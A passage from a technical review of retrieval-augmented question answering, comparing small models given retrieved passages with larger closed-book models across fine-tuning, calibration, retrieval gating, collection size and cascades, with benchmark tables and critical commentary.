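The effect can be much larger with other models. In *Revisiting Robust RAG*, Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025) measured 1.2% exact match on Natural Questions for Llama 2 7B with retrieved passages, and 36.5% after fine-tuning. Yet Kim and Lee had measured 46.2% with a Llama 2 7B that they hadn't fine-tuned. Their passages were better, but most of the 45-point difference must come from the prompt and the form of the answers.

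Pandey tried three versions of the prompt, which made little difference. They scored 12.0%, 12.5% and 9.0%, all below the closed-book score of 19.5%, including the one that told the reader to use the text only if it helped. But this test covered only the 3B model with ordinary search results. Prompts do seem to matter more for small models. *EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) reports that shorter, simpler prompts improved results by 11.2% at 1.5 billion parameters and 2.4% at 32 billion, though on tasks such as using software tools rather than reading passages. A fault in the prompt format is also one possible explanation for SmolLM2's incoherent output in Pandey's test.

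Compressing Pandey's models to 4 bits per parameter is a less likely cause. Derunets (2026), in *Little Brains, Big Feats*, tested 17 compressed models on 500 Russian questions with retrieved text, with language models judging the answers. A 4-bit Qwen3-8B scored 0.72 for correctness, close to GPT-5-mini, and a 4-bit Qwen2.5 7B was also among the strong models. As a check, Pandey tested an uncompressed Llama 3.1 8B, whose score fell from 24.0% closed-book to 17.5% with dense search, but did not give it the oracle passages. Compression may still do more damage to models of 1.5 billion parameters or fewer.

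Fine-tuning helps small readers, as Kim and Lee's T5 models showed, and Flan-T5's training included reading-comprehension tasks. But a small reader can do much better than Pandey's without task-specific training. In *OCC-RAG* (Savkin, Goncharov and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-1.7B answered 47.7% of HotpotQA questions correctly when its prompt contained the supporting passages, compared with about 14% for Qwen2.5 1.5B in Pandey's oracle test. The Qwen3 model is newer, and Savkin and colleagues accepted any reply that contained the reference answer, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the passages either. The experiment still needed is to give Pandey's four models the datasets' own supporting passages and mark their written answers leniently.

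### Training small readers to use the text

Rashtchian, one of Joren's co-authors, lists building small models that are accurate when given sufficient text as an open problem that "should be feasible". To address this, Savkin and colleagues trained two models, OCC-RAG 0.6B and 1.7B, from Qwen3 base models on about 3.25 million synthetic questions. Each example mixes passages that contain the answer with similar ones that don't. The models learn to quote the relevant passages, reason from them and state whether the question is answerable before answering. Training took 17 hours for the smaller model and 28 for the larger, on eight H100 processors.

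Each test prompt contained ten passages, which included all the necessary facts for the first two columns but not for the last. Figures in brackets are for Qwen3's "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering.

| Reader | MuSiQue, right | HotpotQA, right | Unanswerable MuSiQue, declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 13.2% (17.2%) | 34.8% (41.8%) | 6.3% (70.0%) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20.1% (30.7%) | 47.7% (60.9%) | 54.7% (82.8%) |
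| Qwen3-8B | 39.3% (43.9%) | 68.7% (70.3%) | 90.7% (90.3%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% (49.3%) | 70.9% (71.4%) | 80.7% (87.0%) |
| OCC-RAG 0.6B | 36.6% | 57.6% | 86.9% |
| OCC-RAG 1.7B | 38.2% | 60.9% | 87.2% |

On HotpotQA, the smallest model without special training is 36 points behind the 32B model, even though both have the necessary text. Training reduces that difference to 13 points. Even without special training, the 8B model is only 2 points behind the 32B model, but it is 10 points behind on MuSiQue, whose questions combine up to four facts. So the size at which more parameters stop helping depends on how much reasoning the question needs.

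Training did less for the 1.7B model. On HotpotQA it scored the same as the ordinary Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode, though it probably generates much less text. Both trained models' MuSiQue scores may be inflated, because Savkin and colleagues built some of the training questions from MuSiQue passages. Being able to decline is still useful for deferral, and the untrained 0.6B model almost never declined without thinking mode.

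Ding and colleagues fine-tuned readers from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and tested them with the top five results of an ordinary search. They wanted to know whether elaborate training methods still help as models improve, so they varied the passages used in training. A "golden" passage contained the answer where the search had found one, and a "random" passage came from anywhere in the search results. These are exact-match scores on Natural Questions for the Qwen2.5 family:

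| Training passages | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden | 19.3% | 25.6% | 30.1% | 33.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% |
| Random | 16.3% | 24.6% | 29.3% | 34.1% | 36.1% | 40.0% |

Readers of up to 3 billion parameters learned more from golden passages, while larger ones did slightly better with random passages. The choice of passages makes little difference above 1.5 billion parameters. Reader size matters much more, since the 0.5B reader remains about 20 points behind the 72B reader and the 7B reader remains about 5 points behind it.

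In the same study, both Llama 3 models were also fine-tuned on the top search result, unlike Kim and Lee's models, which had no such training. The 8B model then scored 44.4% on Natural Questions and the 70B model 46.1%. On HotpotQA they scored 36.7% and 40.6%. The larger model was therefore ahead by about 2 points on the first test and about 4 on the second, with no sign that fine-tuning favours the smaller one.

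Fine-tuning probably works partly by teaching readers the expected form of an answer. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples and had a language model mark the answers, so wording mattered little. Mistral's accuracy rose from 28.8% to 31.4% on MuSiQue and fell from 46.6% to 43.4% on HotpotQA. Ding and colleagues found much larger gains when scoring by exact match, but they also trained on far more examples.

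### Confidence after training

Ding and colleagues also recorded answer confidence, the average token probability of each answer, for four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. These are the averages on HotpotQA before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on random passages:

| Reader | Before: right answers | Before: wrong answers | After: right answers | After: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
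| Llama 2 7B | 93.8% | 95.8% | 96.5% | 84.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 97.5% | 91.3% | 96.5% | 83.6% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 98.0% | 93.7% | 95.6% | 80.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98.5% | 94.5% | 95.9% | 80.3% |

The table doesn't support the authors' conclusion that more powerful models are naturally well calibrated. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B had an average confidence of about 93% and an exact-match score of 23%. After fine-tuning, the figures were 88% and 36%. The model was still badly overconfident, even if exact match understates its accuracy. The separation between right and wrong answers did improve, from 6 points to 13 for Llama 3 8B and from 4 to 16 for Qwen2.5 7B, which probably makes a confidence threshold more useful. The comparison can't show the effect of size, because all four models are about equally large.

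### Sufficient text does not always close the gap

If the readers' accuracy converges whenever the text is good, the gap should be smaller with sufficient text than with insufficient text. Joren and colleagues' results allow a check, although the smallest model that they split in this way has 27 billion parameters. Google doesn't disclose the size of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is presumably much larger. A language model marked the answers:

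| Dataset | Retrieved text | Gemma 2 27B | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Sufficient | 64.1% | 67.5% | 3.4 points |
| HotpotQA | Insufficient | 37.9% | 49.4% | 11.5 points |
| FreshQA | Sufficient | 27.5% | 89.1% | 61.6 points |
| FreshQA | Insufficient | 6.9% | 41.2% | 34.3 points |
| MuSiQue | Sufficient | 23.3% | 83.4% | 60.1 points |
| MuSiQue | Insufficient | 10.1% | 49.5% | 39.4 points |

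The gap shrinks on HotpotQA, as expected, but grows on MuSiQue and on FreshQA, a set of questions about recent facts. The HotpotQA prompts held only five retrieved passages, while the others held up to 6,000 tokens of text, and Joren and colleagues attribute Gemma's better result on HotpotQA to the shorter text. Gemma's size doesn't explain its failures well, because Mistral 7B did better on MuSiQue as a whole, with 28.8% against 18.4%. The convergence that Kim and Lee saw may therefore require a short prompt, at least for some models.

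The differences are smaller on the hand-labelled cases. When the text was sufficient to answer the question, Gemma answered 71.4% correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash 77.8%, GPT-4o 82.5%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 84.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 85.7%. There were only 63 such cases, so Gemma was 8 answers behind Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemma gave a wrong answer more often than it declined (25.4% of cases against 3.2%), while Claude declined more often than it gave a wrong answer (11.1% against 3.2%).

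Google Research's *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* argues that a system should measure whether the text is enough to answer the question, not just whether it is relevant. Context confidence has the same limitation as relevance, since it can be high even when the text lacks a necessary fact. A large model is more likely than a small one to remember that fact.

### When the passage contradicts memory

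The answer a reader learned in training may also differ from the one in the passage. To test which one the reader uses, Or replaced the correct answer in each oracle passage with an invented name. The original answer still had a probability above the 5% threshold in 34.9% of cases for Qwen2.5 1.5B, 33.1% for 7B, 42.5% for 72B and 47.1% for OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o-mini. So the smaller models followed the passage more often.

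A model can keep only the correct answers it gives closed-book, and GPT-4o-mini had the most of these. As a share of their closed-book successes, the two smaller models kept about 65% and 64%, while the 72B model and GPT-4o-mini each kept about 76%, so size still makes a difference. The paper raises the possibility that the larger models also detected that the invented names were implausible.

Savkin and colleagues found no steady trend with model size in how often models answered from memory instead of from the passage. They used passages with false statements and computed a memorisation ratio, which is the number of remembered answers divided by the total of remembered answers and answers from the passage. For Qwen3 models without thinking mode, the ratio was 9.0% at 0.6 billion parameters, 12.7% at 1.7 billion, 9.2% at 8 billion, 13.1% at 14 billion and 11.5% at 32 billion. The four Gemma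 3 models, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, all had ratios between 7.6% and 8.9%. Training reduced the ratio to about 5% for both OCC-RAG models.

Large models sometimes replace a correct answer with a wrong one when given a passage. In tests by Maekawa and colleagues, GPT-3.5 without a passage correctly answered that George H. W. Bush had attended Yale. Given a passage about his presidential library, which is on the campus of Texas A&M University, it answered Texas A&M. A passage about Ellen Litman helped, correcting the model's answer from Stanford to Pittsburgh.

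Which habit is better depends on how often each source is right. Suppose the passage gives the right answer with probability p and the model's memory with probability m, independently of each other. As with the choice between two models, the cases where both are right cancel out, so the passage is the better choice when p > m. With invented figures:

| Passage right | Memory right | Only the passage is right | Only memory is right | Better choice |
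|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% (small model) | 64% | 4% | Passage |
| 80% | 70% (large model) | 24% | 14% | Passage |
| 50% | 20% (small model) | 40% | 10% | Passage |
| 50% | 70% (large model) | 15% | 35% | Memory |

A small model should nearly always accept the passage, because its memory is seldom the better source. A large model should accept it when the search is reliable, and when the facts have changed since its training or appear only in private documents. Its memory is more useful when the search has failed or someone has planted false text in the collection. The passage and the model's memory aren't independent, since well-known facts are easier both to find and to remember.

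Training a reader to trust the text makes it more dependent on the quality of the collection. Savkin and colleagues give the example of a passage claiming that Charles de Gaulle became the first US president. Asked who the first president was, OCC-RAG 1.7B and Llama 3.3 70B both answered "Charles de Gaulle", while the older Llama 3 8B answered "George Washington". Savkin and colleagues count following the passage as correct, which it is for a company that wants answers only from its own documents. On general questions, however, a false passage with a high context confidence will lead the small reader to answer wrongly, even when it has memorised the right answer.

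## Experiments comparing a small model with retrieval to a large model without it

An operator with a limited budget may have to choose between better search and a larger model. To test this directly, researchers give a small model retrieved passages and compare its score with that of a large model answering the same questions without retrieval. The small model scores much higher in some of these tests and clearly lower in others, mostly because of differences in the collections it searches.

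### Rare facts and well-known ones

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) ran an early version of the test in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, by putting facts from a database into templates such as "Who was the director of …?". They measured how well known each subject was by its monthly Wikipedia page views. They tested ten models, from 1.3 billion parameters up to OpenAI's GPT-3, without retrieval and with one retrieved paragraph.

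Without retrieval, GPT-3 answered 35% of the questions in PopQA correctly, and a 20-billion-parameter model answered 25%. Larger models did better mostly on questions about well-known subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the most obscure subjects, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and GPT-3 scored 19%. A 2.7-billion-parameter model given one retrieved paragraph beat GPT-3 without retrieval, both on these 4,000 questions and on PopQA as a whole.

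Retrieval also corrected some of GPT-3's wrong answers and made some of its right answers wrong, with a rescue rate of 17% and a harm rate of 10%. The retrieved paragraph contained the right answer for 88% of the rescued questions but only 14% of the harmed ones. For example, GPT-3 correctly named Sanjay Leela Bhansali from memory as the director of the film *Black*, but answered "Noel Black" when the search returned a biography of a director by that name.

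Mallen and colleagues therefore let the system search only when a subject's page views were below a threshold. The best GPT-3 system with this rule scored 46.5%, 5.3 points more than the best system without it. Models under 10 billion parameters gained much less, because at the best threshold they searched for nearly every question. GPT-3 paired with BM25 searched for 40% of questions.

PopQA probably favours retrieval more than ordinary questions would, because ordinary question sets such as Natural Questions mostly concern well-known subjects. The prompts may also have favoured the small models, since they contained 15 worked examples for every model except GPT-3, which got none because of the cost.

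### One small model, two collections

Dong and colleagues provide a much newer comparison, with about 2,000 questions per setting. They used the same dense retriever to give Qwen3-8B passages either from a small pool that came with each question and usually contained the answer, or from an index of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages. The table shows accuracy under the looser marking rule and F1.

| Reader | Passages | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA F1 | Natural Questions accuracy | Natural Questions F1 |
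|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 54.1% | 0.540 | 23.7% | 0.266 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 from pools | 84.1% | 0.819 | 65.9% | 0.674 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 from Wikipedia | 55.5% | 0.559 | 32.3% | 0.353 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 68.2% | 0.589 | 34.8% | 0.264 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5 from Wikipedia | 61.6% | 0.477 | 34.6% | 0.215 |

With passages from the pools, the 8B model is 16 points more accurate than the closed-book 32B model on TriviaQA and 31 points more accurate on Natural Questions. With passages from Wikipedia, it is 13 points less accurate than the 32B model on TriviaQA and 2.5 points less accurate on Natural Questions. The questions and the 8B model are the same in both comparisons, so changing the collection is enough to reverse which model is more accurate.

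A real search engine would probably fall somewhere between these two sources. The pools are close to oracle passages, which no operator has for new questions. The Wikipedia index is a fairly weak source, since it has about a sixth as many passages as the usual 21 million and Dong and colleagues describe no reranker. To match the 32B model on TriviaQA, the 8B model would need a search engine that closes 44% of the gap between its scores with the two sources ((68.2 − 55.5) / (84.1 − 55.5)). On Natural Questions, 7% would be enough. Kim and Lee's results are consistent with this. With their reranker, Llama 3 8B was 2 points behind the closed-book 70B model on TriviaQA and 8 points ahead on Natural Questions.

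The result also depends on the marking rule. Under F1, the 8B model with Wikipedia passages beats the closed-book 32B model on Natural Questions, 0.353 to 0.264, and is only 3 points behind on TriviaQA. This is probably because of answer length. Dong and colleagues' timings suggest that the 32B model's closed-book answers on Natural Questions are about 13 tokens long and the 8B model's about five. The 8B model's small deficit on Natural Questions is therefore doubtful, but its large advantage with the pools holds under both measures.

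In smaller runs by the same researchers, the content of the collection seemed to matter more than having a separate pool for each question. When they searched a shared collection instead of the separate pools, the 8B model's accuracy with five passages fell only from 78.7% to 77.0% on TriviaQA and from 68.5% to 65.3% on Natural Questions. The shared collection is presumably far smaller than the Wikipedia index, so its size may also have helped. In another run, Qwen3-1.7B with pool passages scored 67.2% on 591 TriviaQA questions, close to the closed-book 32B model's 69.2%, though with so few questions the 2-point difference could easily be noise.

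Results are also mixed in specialist subjects. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Qwen2.5 72B scored 85.6% closed-book on biomedical multiple-choice questions, over 2 points more than any 7B model with any search method. Retrieval often made the small models less accurate. Mistral 7B, for example, fell from 75.7% to between 68.6% and 72.3%, depending on the collection searched. But *D2-RAG* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B with retrieval surpassed closed-book Llama 3.1 70B on MedMCQA. Retrieval alone may not account for that result, because the system also used a trained model to decide when to search and changed how the 8B model chose its words.

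On 250 questions about fusion physics, *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) found that retrieval raised the score of a small Gemma 4 model from 34.7 to 49.4 at best. That closed about half of the gap to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which scored 63.2 without retrieval and gained only about a point from the same search tools.

### Why Wikipedia passages lower the larger model's score

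Five Wikipedia passages raise the 8B model's TriviaQA accuracy by about 1 point and lower the 32B model's by almost 7. The rescue and harm rates suggest a simpler explanation than the larger model being easier to mislead. The table shows the harm rate divided by the share of questions each model answers correctly closed-book, and the rescue rate divided by the share it gets wrong.

| Reader | Test | Right closed-book | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
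|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 54.1% | 24% | 32% |
| Qwen3-32B | TriviaQA | 68.2% | 23% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | Natural Questions | 23.7% | 35% | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | Natural Questions | 34.8% | 36% | 19% |

On each test, the two models lose almost the same fraction of their right answers. The larger one simply has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct. Passages help on average only if the corrections outnumber the losses. If k is the closed-book accuracy, the 32B model's TriviaQA rates give the condition

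0.29 × (1 − k) > 0.23 × k,

which holds when k is below about 56%. The 8B model, at 54.1%, is just below that level, and the 32B model is well above it. A better search would raise the limit by correcting more answers and spoiling fewer. As closed-book accuracy improves, the same search engine can therefore turn from a benefit into a cost.

Dong and colleagues don't classify the spoiled answers. Some are probably cases of mistaken identity, as with Noel Black, and others may be refusals. *MuninAI* (2026), a study of research assistants that search scientific abstracts, found that retrieval lowered the scores of all three models tested. When the search missed the relevant document, the two Qwen models often answered that the information was unavailable. One declined 75% of questions with retrieval and 23% without it, and the other declined 50% with it and 4% without. The third model's score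 fell for a different reason.

### Searching only when the closed-book answer looks doubtful

Retrieved passages correct some of a model's answers but make others wrong, so a system might do better to retrieve only when the model seems unsure. Dong and colleagues tested this by first having the model answer every question without passages. The system kept the most confident answers and gave the model one or five passages for each of the remaining questions.

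They compared this with the best simple policy. A simple policy ignores the question and uses a fixed number of passages or a random mixture, such as one passage for a random half of the questions. Both policies had the same cap on the average number of passages per question. The first three columns of figures show the confidence-based policy's gain in accuracy over the best simple one, in percentage points. The last two repeat the comparison with simple policies that take the same time.

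| Reader and source | Test | Cap of 0.5 | Cap of 2 | Cap of 3 | Equal time, cap of 0.5 | Equal time, cap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, pools | TriviaQA | +7.5 | +1.1 | +0.8 | −6.1 | −3.0 |
| 8B, pools | Natural Questions | +5.4 | +0.2 | −0.3 | −16.2 | −3.3 |
| 8B, pools | MS MARCO | +2.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −6.2 | −0.4 |
| 8B, Wikipedia | TriviaQA | +3.7 | +5.1 | +4.8 | +3.1 | +4.4 |
| 8B, Wikipedia | Natural Questions | +2.9 | +0.6 | +0.6 | −2.5 | −2.7 |
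| 32B, Wikipedia | TriviaQA | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| 32B, Wikipedia | Natural Questions | +1.2 | +3.5 | +3.9 | +1.1 | +3.2 |

(MS MARCO is a set of questions that people typed into Microsoft's search engine. Its labels are noisy, with errors in 12.5% of a sample checked by hand.)

When the cap is half a passage per question, using confidence helps in every setting, because some questions must go without a passage and choosing them by confidence works better than choosing at random. At a cap of one, the gain is close to zero with the pools, because their passages rarely turn a right answer into a wrong one. With Wikipedia, the gain is 4.9 points for the 8B model on TriviaQA, 1.7 for the 32B model on Natural Questions and 1.0 for the 32B model on TriviaQA.

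With the pools, when Dong and colleagues also allowed slightly better simple policies, with two or three passages per question, these beat the confidence-based policy by 1.3 points on TriviaQA at a cap of two and by 2.1 points on Natural Questions at a cap of three. The 32B model's gain on Natural Questions is also uncertain, because it shrinks from 3.5 points to 0.4 when F1 replaces the looser marking rule.

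Even with gating, the 8B model is less accurate than the closed-book 32B model on TriviaQA. With Wikipedia passages and a cap of two, the gated system scores about 60%, compared with 68.2% for the 32B model. The search is so weak that even a perfect choice between the closed-book answer and the five-passage answer would give 54.1 + 14.7 = 68.8%, about the same as the 32B model.

A model's confidence in its closed-book answer is useful for deciding whether to add a first passage, but not for deciding whether to go from one passage to five. For each step, Dong and colleagues took the questions whose answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong, and measured how well low closed-book confidence separated the first group from the second. The AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.74 for the first passage, and between 0.44 and 0.58 for the step from one passage to five. A confident closed-book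 answer is usually right, so a passage can rarely correct it but can make it wrong. Whether four more passages help depends largely on what the first one contained, and the closed-book answer is given without that passage.

The retriever's similarity scores, a simple form of context confidence, sometimes do better than closed-book confidence on the second step. They reached 0.69 on the Natural Questions pools, compared with 0.50 for closed-book confidence, but had no clear effect on Wikipedia. On the first step with Wikipedia passages, they reached 0.71 to 0.76, which was about as good as closed-book confidence or better.

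That result suggests a gate that would need less computation than the one in the experiment. Dong and colleagues point out that retriever scores can't help a system skip the search, because the scores exist only after the search. But the search takes only 18 milliseconds in their set-up, so a system could search every time and use the scores to decide whether to show the passages to the reader. The reader would then have to write only one answer. Dong and colleagues did not test such a gate. Kim and Lee's mixed strategy works similarly, except that a different model gives the closed-book answer.

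### The time that a closed-book answer takes

The caps limit the number of passages but don't account for the time spent on the closed-book answer. For the 8B model on TriviaQA, that answer takes 107 milliseconds, while searching the pools and answering from one passage takes 146, so the gate saves time only if it skips retrieval for more than 73% of questions. At a cap of two passages, the policy that Dong and colleagues selected for these questions skipped retrieval for only 19%.

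At equal time, all the gains with the pools become losses, because the system would do better to spend that time reading a passage for every question. The gains remain in three of the four Wikipedia settings, where the gate skips the search for 60 to 86% of questions at a cap of two. Finding the right policy for a new system is also difficult. For the 8B model on TriviaQA with Wikipedia, only 17% of simulated pilot tests with 400 labelled questions led to the same choice as the full data.

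A shorter draft could save time. *TARG* (2025) measures the model's uncertainty over the first few tokens of a closed-book draft, before the model writes a full answer. The published version, *Retrieval as a Decision* (Wang et al., 2026), reports that the method cut retrieval by 70 to 90% and took little more time than never searching. The method should help most when answers are long. The 8B model's TriviaQA answers have only about four tokens, at about 27 milliseconds each, so a draft could hardly be much shorter.

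In these timings, the 8B model takes 276 milliseconds to search a pool and answer a TriviaQA question from five passages, or 201 milliseconds with Wikipedia, while the 32B model takes 394 milliseconds to answer closed-book. The small model is faster although it reads far more text, because writing a token takes much longer than reading one. Counting only arithmetic operations would favour the closed-book model more than these timings do. The timings are for one question at a time on a single processor, and the relative times could differ on a busy server that handles many questions together.

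### One error limit for both kinds of answer

The experiments so far require an answer to every question. *BalanceRAG* declines to answer when its answers with and without retrieval are both too uncertain. It sets an uncertainty threshold for each so that at most a chosen share of the answers it gives are wrong.

The method tries many pairs of thresholds on questions with known answers. For each pair, it counts the errors among the accepted answers and applies a binomial test, the calculation behind the Clopper–Pearson limit. For example, if the true error rate were 10%, the chance of 80 or fewer errors in 1,000 accepted answers would be about 2%, so a count that low is good evidence that the true rate is below 10%.

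Shen's correction would divide the permitted risk of a false pass equally among hundreds of pairs, which is safe but very strict. *BalanceRAG* instead starts by giving the whole permitted risk of 10% to one promising pair. If that pair passes, its share goes to neighbouring pairs that accept slightly more answers, and so on. The method then chooses the passing pair that accepts the most answers.

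Setting the thresholds together has an advantage over setting them one after the other, because only the combined answers have to meet the limit. On TriviaQA, with Llama 3.1 8B and a 10% limit, the joint method kept 2,073 right answers out of about 3,180 questions. Always retrieving kept 1,856, answering closed-book kept 1,587, and setting the thresholds separately kept 1,553. The joint method met its limit in 94% of 500 random splits of the data, compared with 40% for choosing the pair of thresholds that looked best on the sample.

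The joint method did not outperform always retrieving in every test. On Natural Questions with a 15% limit, always retrieving kept 734 right answers and the joint method kept 709. Always retrieving was also better for both Qwen3 models on TriviaQA. The retrieval collections consisted of the evidence that came with the datasets, so they resemble Dong and colleagues' pools more than an open search, and retrieval did little harm that the joint method could avoid.

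The same paper lists error rates with and without retrieval for eight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Qwen3-4B with retrieval answered 87.5% of TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 80.8% for Qwen3-14B without retrieval. On Natural Questions, the figures were 86.7% and 67.0%. The sets of questions differ slightly between models.

These scores depend on a very lenient marking rule, which accepts an answer if a model rates it as similar enough in meaning to the reference. Under this rule, Qwen2.5 3B with retrieval scored slightly higher on TriviaQA than Qwen2.5 7B without it, 84.4% to 83.0%. When a language model judged the answers instead, the 3B model scored 73.4% and the 7B model 80.8%. Retrieval also lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score under the judge, from 87.2% to 73.1%, although it raised the score under the similarity rule.

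*BalanceRAG* also undercounts computation. It reports a saving over always retrieving because, at a 12% error limit, Qwen2.5 7B answered 62% of TriviaQA questions without a search. But its default uncertainty score requires 20 sampled answers per question, which the paper doesn't count. Including them would probably remove the saving. The method also works with uncertainty scores that need only one answer, but in a test with Qwen2.5 7B, one such score let the system answer 70% of questions at a 10% error limit, compared with 84% for the default.

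### A larger collection instead of a larger reader

If the collection decides whether a small model can win, an operator might spend money on documents instead of parameters. *Less LLM, More Documents* measured this exchange with Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The collection held 264 million web pages, divided into 12 equal parts. For each question, the system found ten documents, cut them into chunks and gave the reader the best eight. The table shows how many parts a smaller reader needed to match the next larger one with a single part. (WebQuestions is a set of questions from Google's search suggestions.)

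| Smaller reader | Larger reader | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1.7B | 6 | 10 | 9 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 4B | 8B | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 8B | 14B | 2 | 2 | 1 |

For readers with at least 4 billion parameters, doubling or tripling the collection improved accuracy about as much as doubling the model's size. On Natural Questions, the 4B reader with three parts of the collection scored 34.3% exact match, compared with 32.5% for the 14B reader with one part. The 0.6B reader scored only 25.1% with all twelve parts.

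But the larger reader also improves with the larger collection. With all twelve parts, the 14B reader scored 37.7% and the 4B reader 34.9%, so the gap between them narrowed only from 4.0 points to 2.8. Using a larger collection to make up for a smaller model makes sense when an operator can add documents but can't run a larger model. Adding documents beyond about five parts didn't reliably change any reader's score.

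A larger document collection helped mainly by making the prompt more likely to contain the answer. When the prompt did contain it, the readers used it about equally well whatever the size of the collection. The 1.7B and 4B readers seemed to use it better than the 14B reader, but this may be unfair to the 14B reader because the comparison counts only the questions each reader failed without retrieval. The 14B reader could answer more of the easy questions from memory, so its remaining questions were probably harder.

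Searching the extra documents adds almost no computation. The paper estimates about 7 million operations to search one part and 1.7 trillion for the smallest reader to process the prompt and answer. The estimate omits storage and appears to omit the reranker. At four bytes per number, 264 million vectors of 1,024 numbers each take up about 1.1 terabytes. Because every reader in the comparison uses retrieval, the study can't show how many documents a small model needs to match a large one that answers closed-book.

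The results may not carry over to private documents. Web pages like these may have been in the readers' training data, and *NanoKnow* found that small models answered more accurately when the answer had appeared in their training data. A larger collection can also make the search worse. *When More Documents Hurt RAG* describes a system for Wyoming's transport department whose accuracy fell from 75% to below 40% as its collection grew from 54 documents to 1,128. The search increasingly returned passages similar to the question but from the wrong context. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) kept the reader fixed and found that the ranking of search methods depended on the size of the collection, with word-matching search ahead on the largest, so a growing collection may need a different search method.

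## Experiments that send low-confidence questions to a larger model

In a cascade, the small model answers every question first, and the system compares the model's confidence in its answer with a threshold. If the confidence is high enough, the user gets that answer. Otherwise, the large model answers the question from scratch, and the user gets its answer instead. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, the system returns the small model's answer if its confidence is 0.93 but calls the large model if it is 0.55.

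In routing, a router reads the question, and sometimes the retrieved passages, and picks one model before either writes anything. Kim and Lee's mixed strategy works this way. As *Large Language Models over Networks* (2026) explains, a separate router can use only surface features that take little compute to extract, while a cascade gets a better signal by having a model attempt an answer first. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *SATER* that cascades typically give better accuracy for the money than routing but respond more slowly.

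FrugalGPT, published in 2024, chose both the models in a cascade and the thresholds between them from a pool of candidates. AutoMix, also published in 2024, had the small model check its own answer before the system decided whether to send the question to a larger model.

### Three model families in four languages

Hossen and colleagues tested cascades that paired Qwen3 1.7B with 4B, Gemma 3 1B with 4B, and Llama 3.2 1B with 3B. They gave both models in each pair the same multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks, in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. Belebele has 900 reading-comprehension questions per language, each with a passage. SIB-200 has 204 texts per language to sort by topic, and MMLU-ProX-Lite has 658 knowledge and reasoning questions per language with no passage.

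None of these tests involves a search. Belebele is the closest to retrieval-based question answering, because its passages work like oracle passages.

The cascade deferred to the larger model the questions on which the small model had the narrowest margin between its two most probable options. The table shows accuracy when the cascade deferred half of the questions, and when a perfect router chose the half to defer based on which answers were right. The last two columns give the reliability gap in each half, in percentage points, calculated from the published scores.

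| Test | Family | Small model | Large model | Half deferred by confidence | Perfect router | Gap, less confident half | Gap, more confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | Qwen3 | 48.7% | 74.5% | 66.3% | 79.4% | 35 | 16 |
| Belebele | Gemma 3 | 39.0% | 71.6% | 58.0% | 78.3% | 38 | 27 |
| Belebele | Llama 3.2 | 36.9% | 63.5% | 51.6% | 72.4% | 29 | 24 |
| SIB-200 | Qwen3 | 75.3% | 84.3% | 83.2% | 87.9% | 16 | 2 |
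| SIB-200 | Gemma 3 | 53.6% | 86.2% | 72.2% | 88.7% | 37 | 28 |
| SIB-200 | Llama 3.2 | 57.4% | 83.2% | 76.0% | 88.0% | 37 | 14 |
| MMLU-ProX-Lite | Qwen3 | 20.8% | 29.3% | 24.9% | 36.2% | 8 | 9 |
| MMLU-ProX-Lite | Gemma 3 | 15.7% | 26.0% | 19.9% | 33.7% | 8 | 12 |
| MMLU-ProX-Lite | Llama 3.2 | 14.8% | 23.6% | 20.3% | 32.7% | 11 | 7 |

For Qwen3 on Belebele, overall accuracy rises by 17.6 points when the larger model answers the half of the questions on which the smaller model is less confident. That gain comes from only half of the questions, so the accuracy gap between the two models on that half is about 35 points. Having the larger model answer the other half too would add another 8.2 points, so the gap there is about 16 points.

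On Belebele and SIB-200, the accuracy gap between the small and larger models shrinks as the small model's confidence rises, but it nearly closes only for Qwen3 on SIB-200. On Belebele, the larger model is still 16 to 27 points ahead on the half of questions where the small model is more confident. That half covers a wide range of confidence, so the gap may be narrower among the most confident tenth of answers.

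Overall, the Belebele gaps are 25.8 to 32.6 points, even though both models in each pair are given the passage. Language explains part of the gap for Qwen3, which falls to 16 points in English, but the other two pairs still have gaps of 36 to 37 points in English. Models of about 1 billion parameters seem to read too poorly for a good passage to make up the difference.

Hossen and colleagues also measured how well low confidence identifies the errors that the large model corrects. The average AUROC was 0.612 on Belebele and 0.705 on SIB-200, so confidence was useful, but using it to choose which questions to defer missed most of the possible benefit. With half of the questions deferred, the cascade beat random deferral by 1.4 to 4.7 points on Belebele and by 2.5 to 5.6 points on SIB-200. The perfect router beat random deferral by 18 to 23 points on Belebele and by 8 to 19 points on SIB-200.

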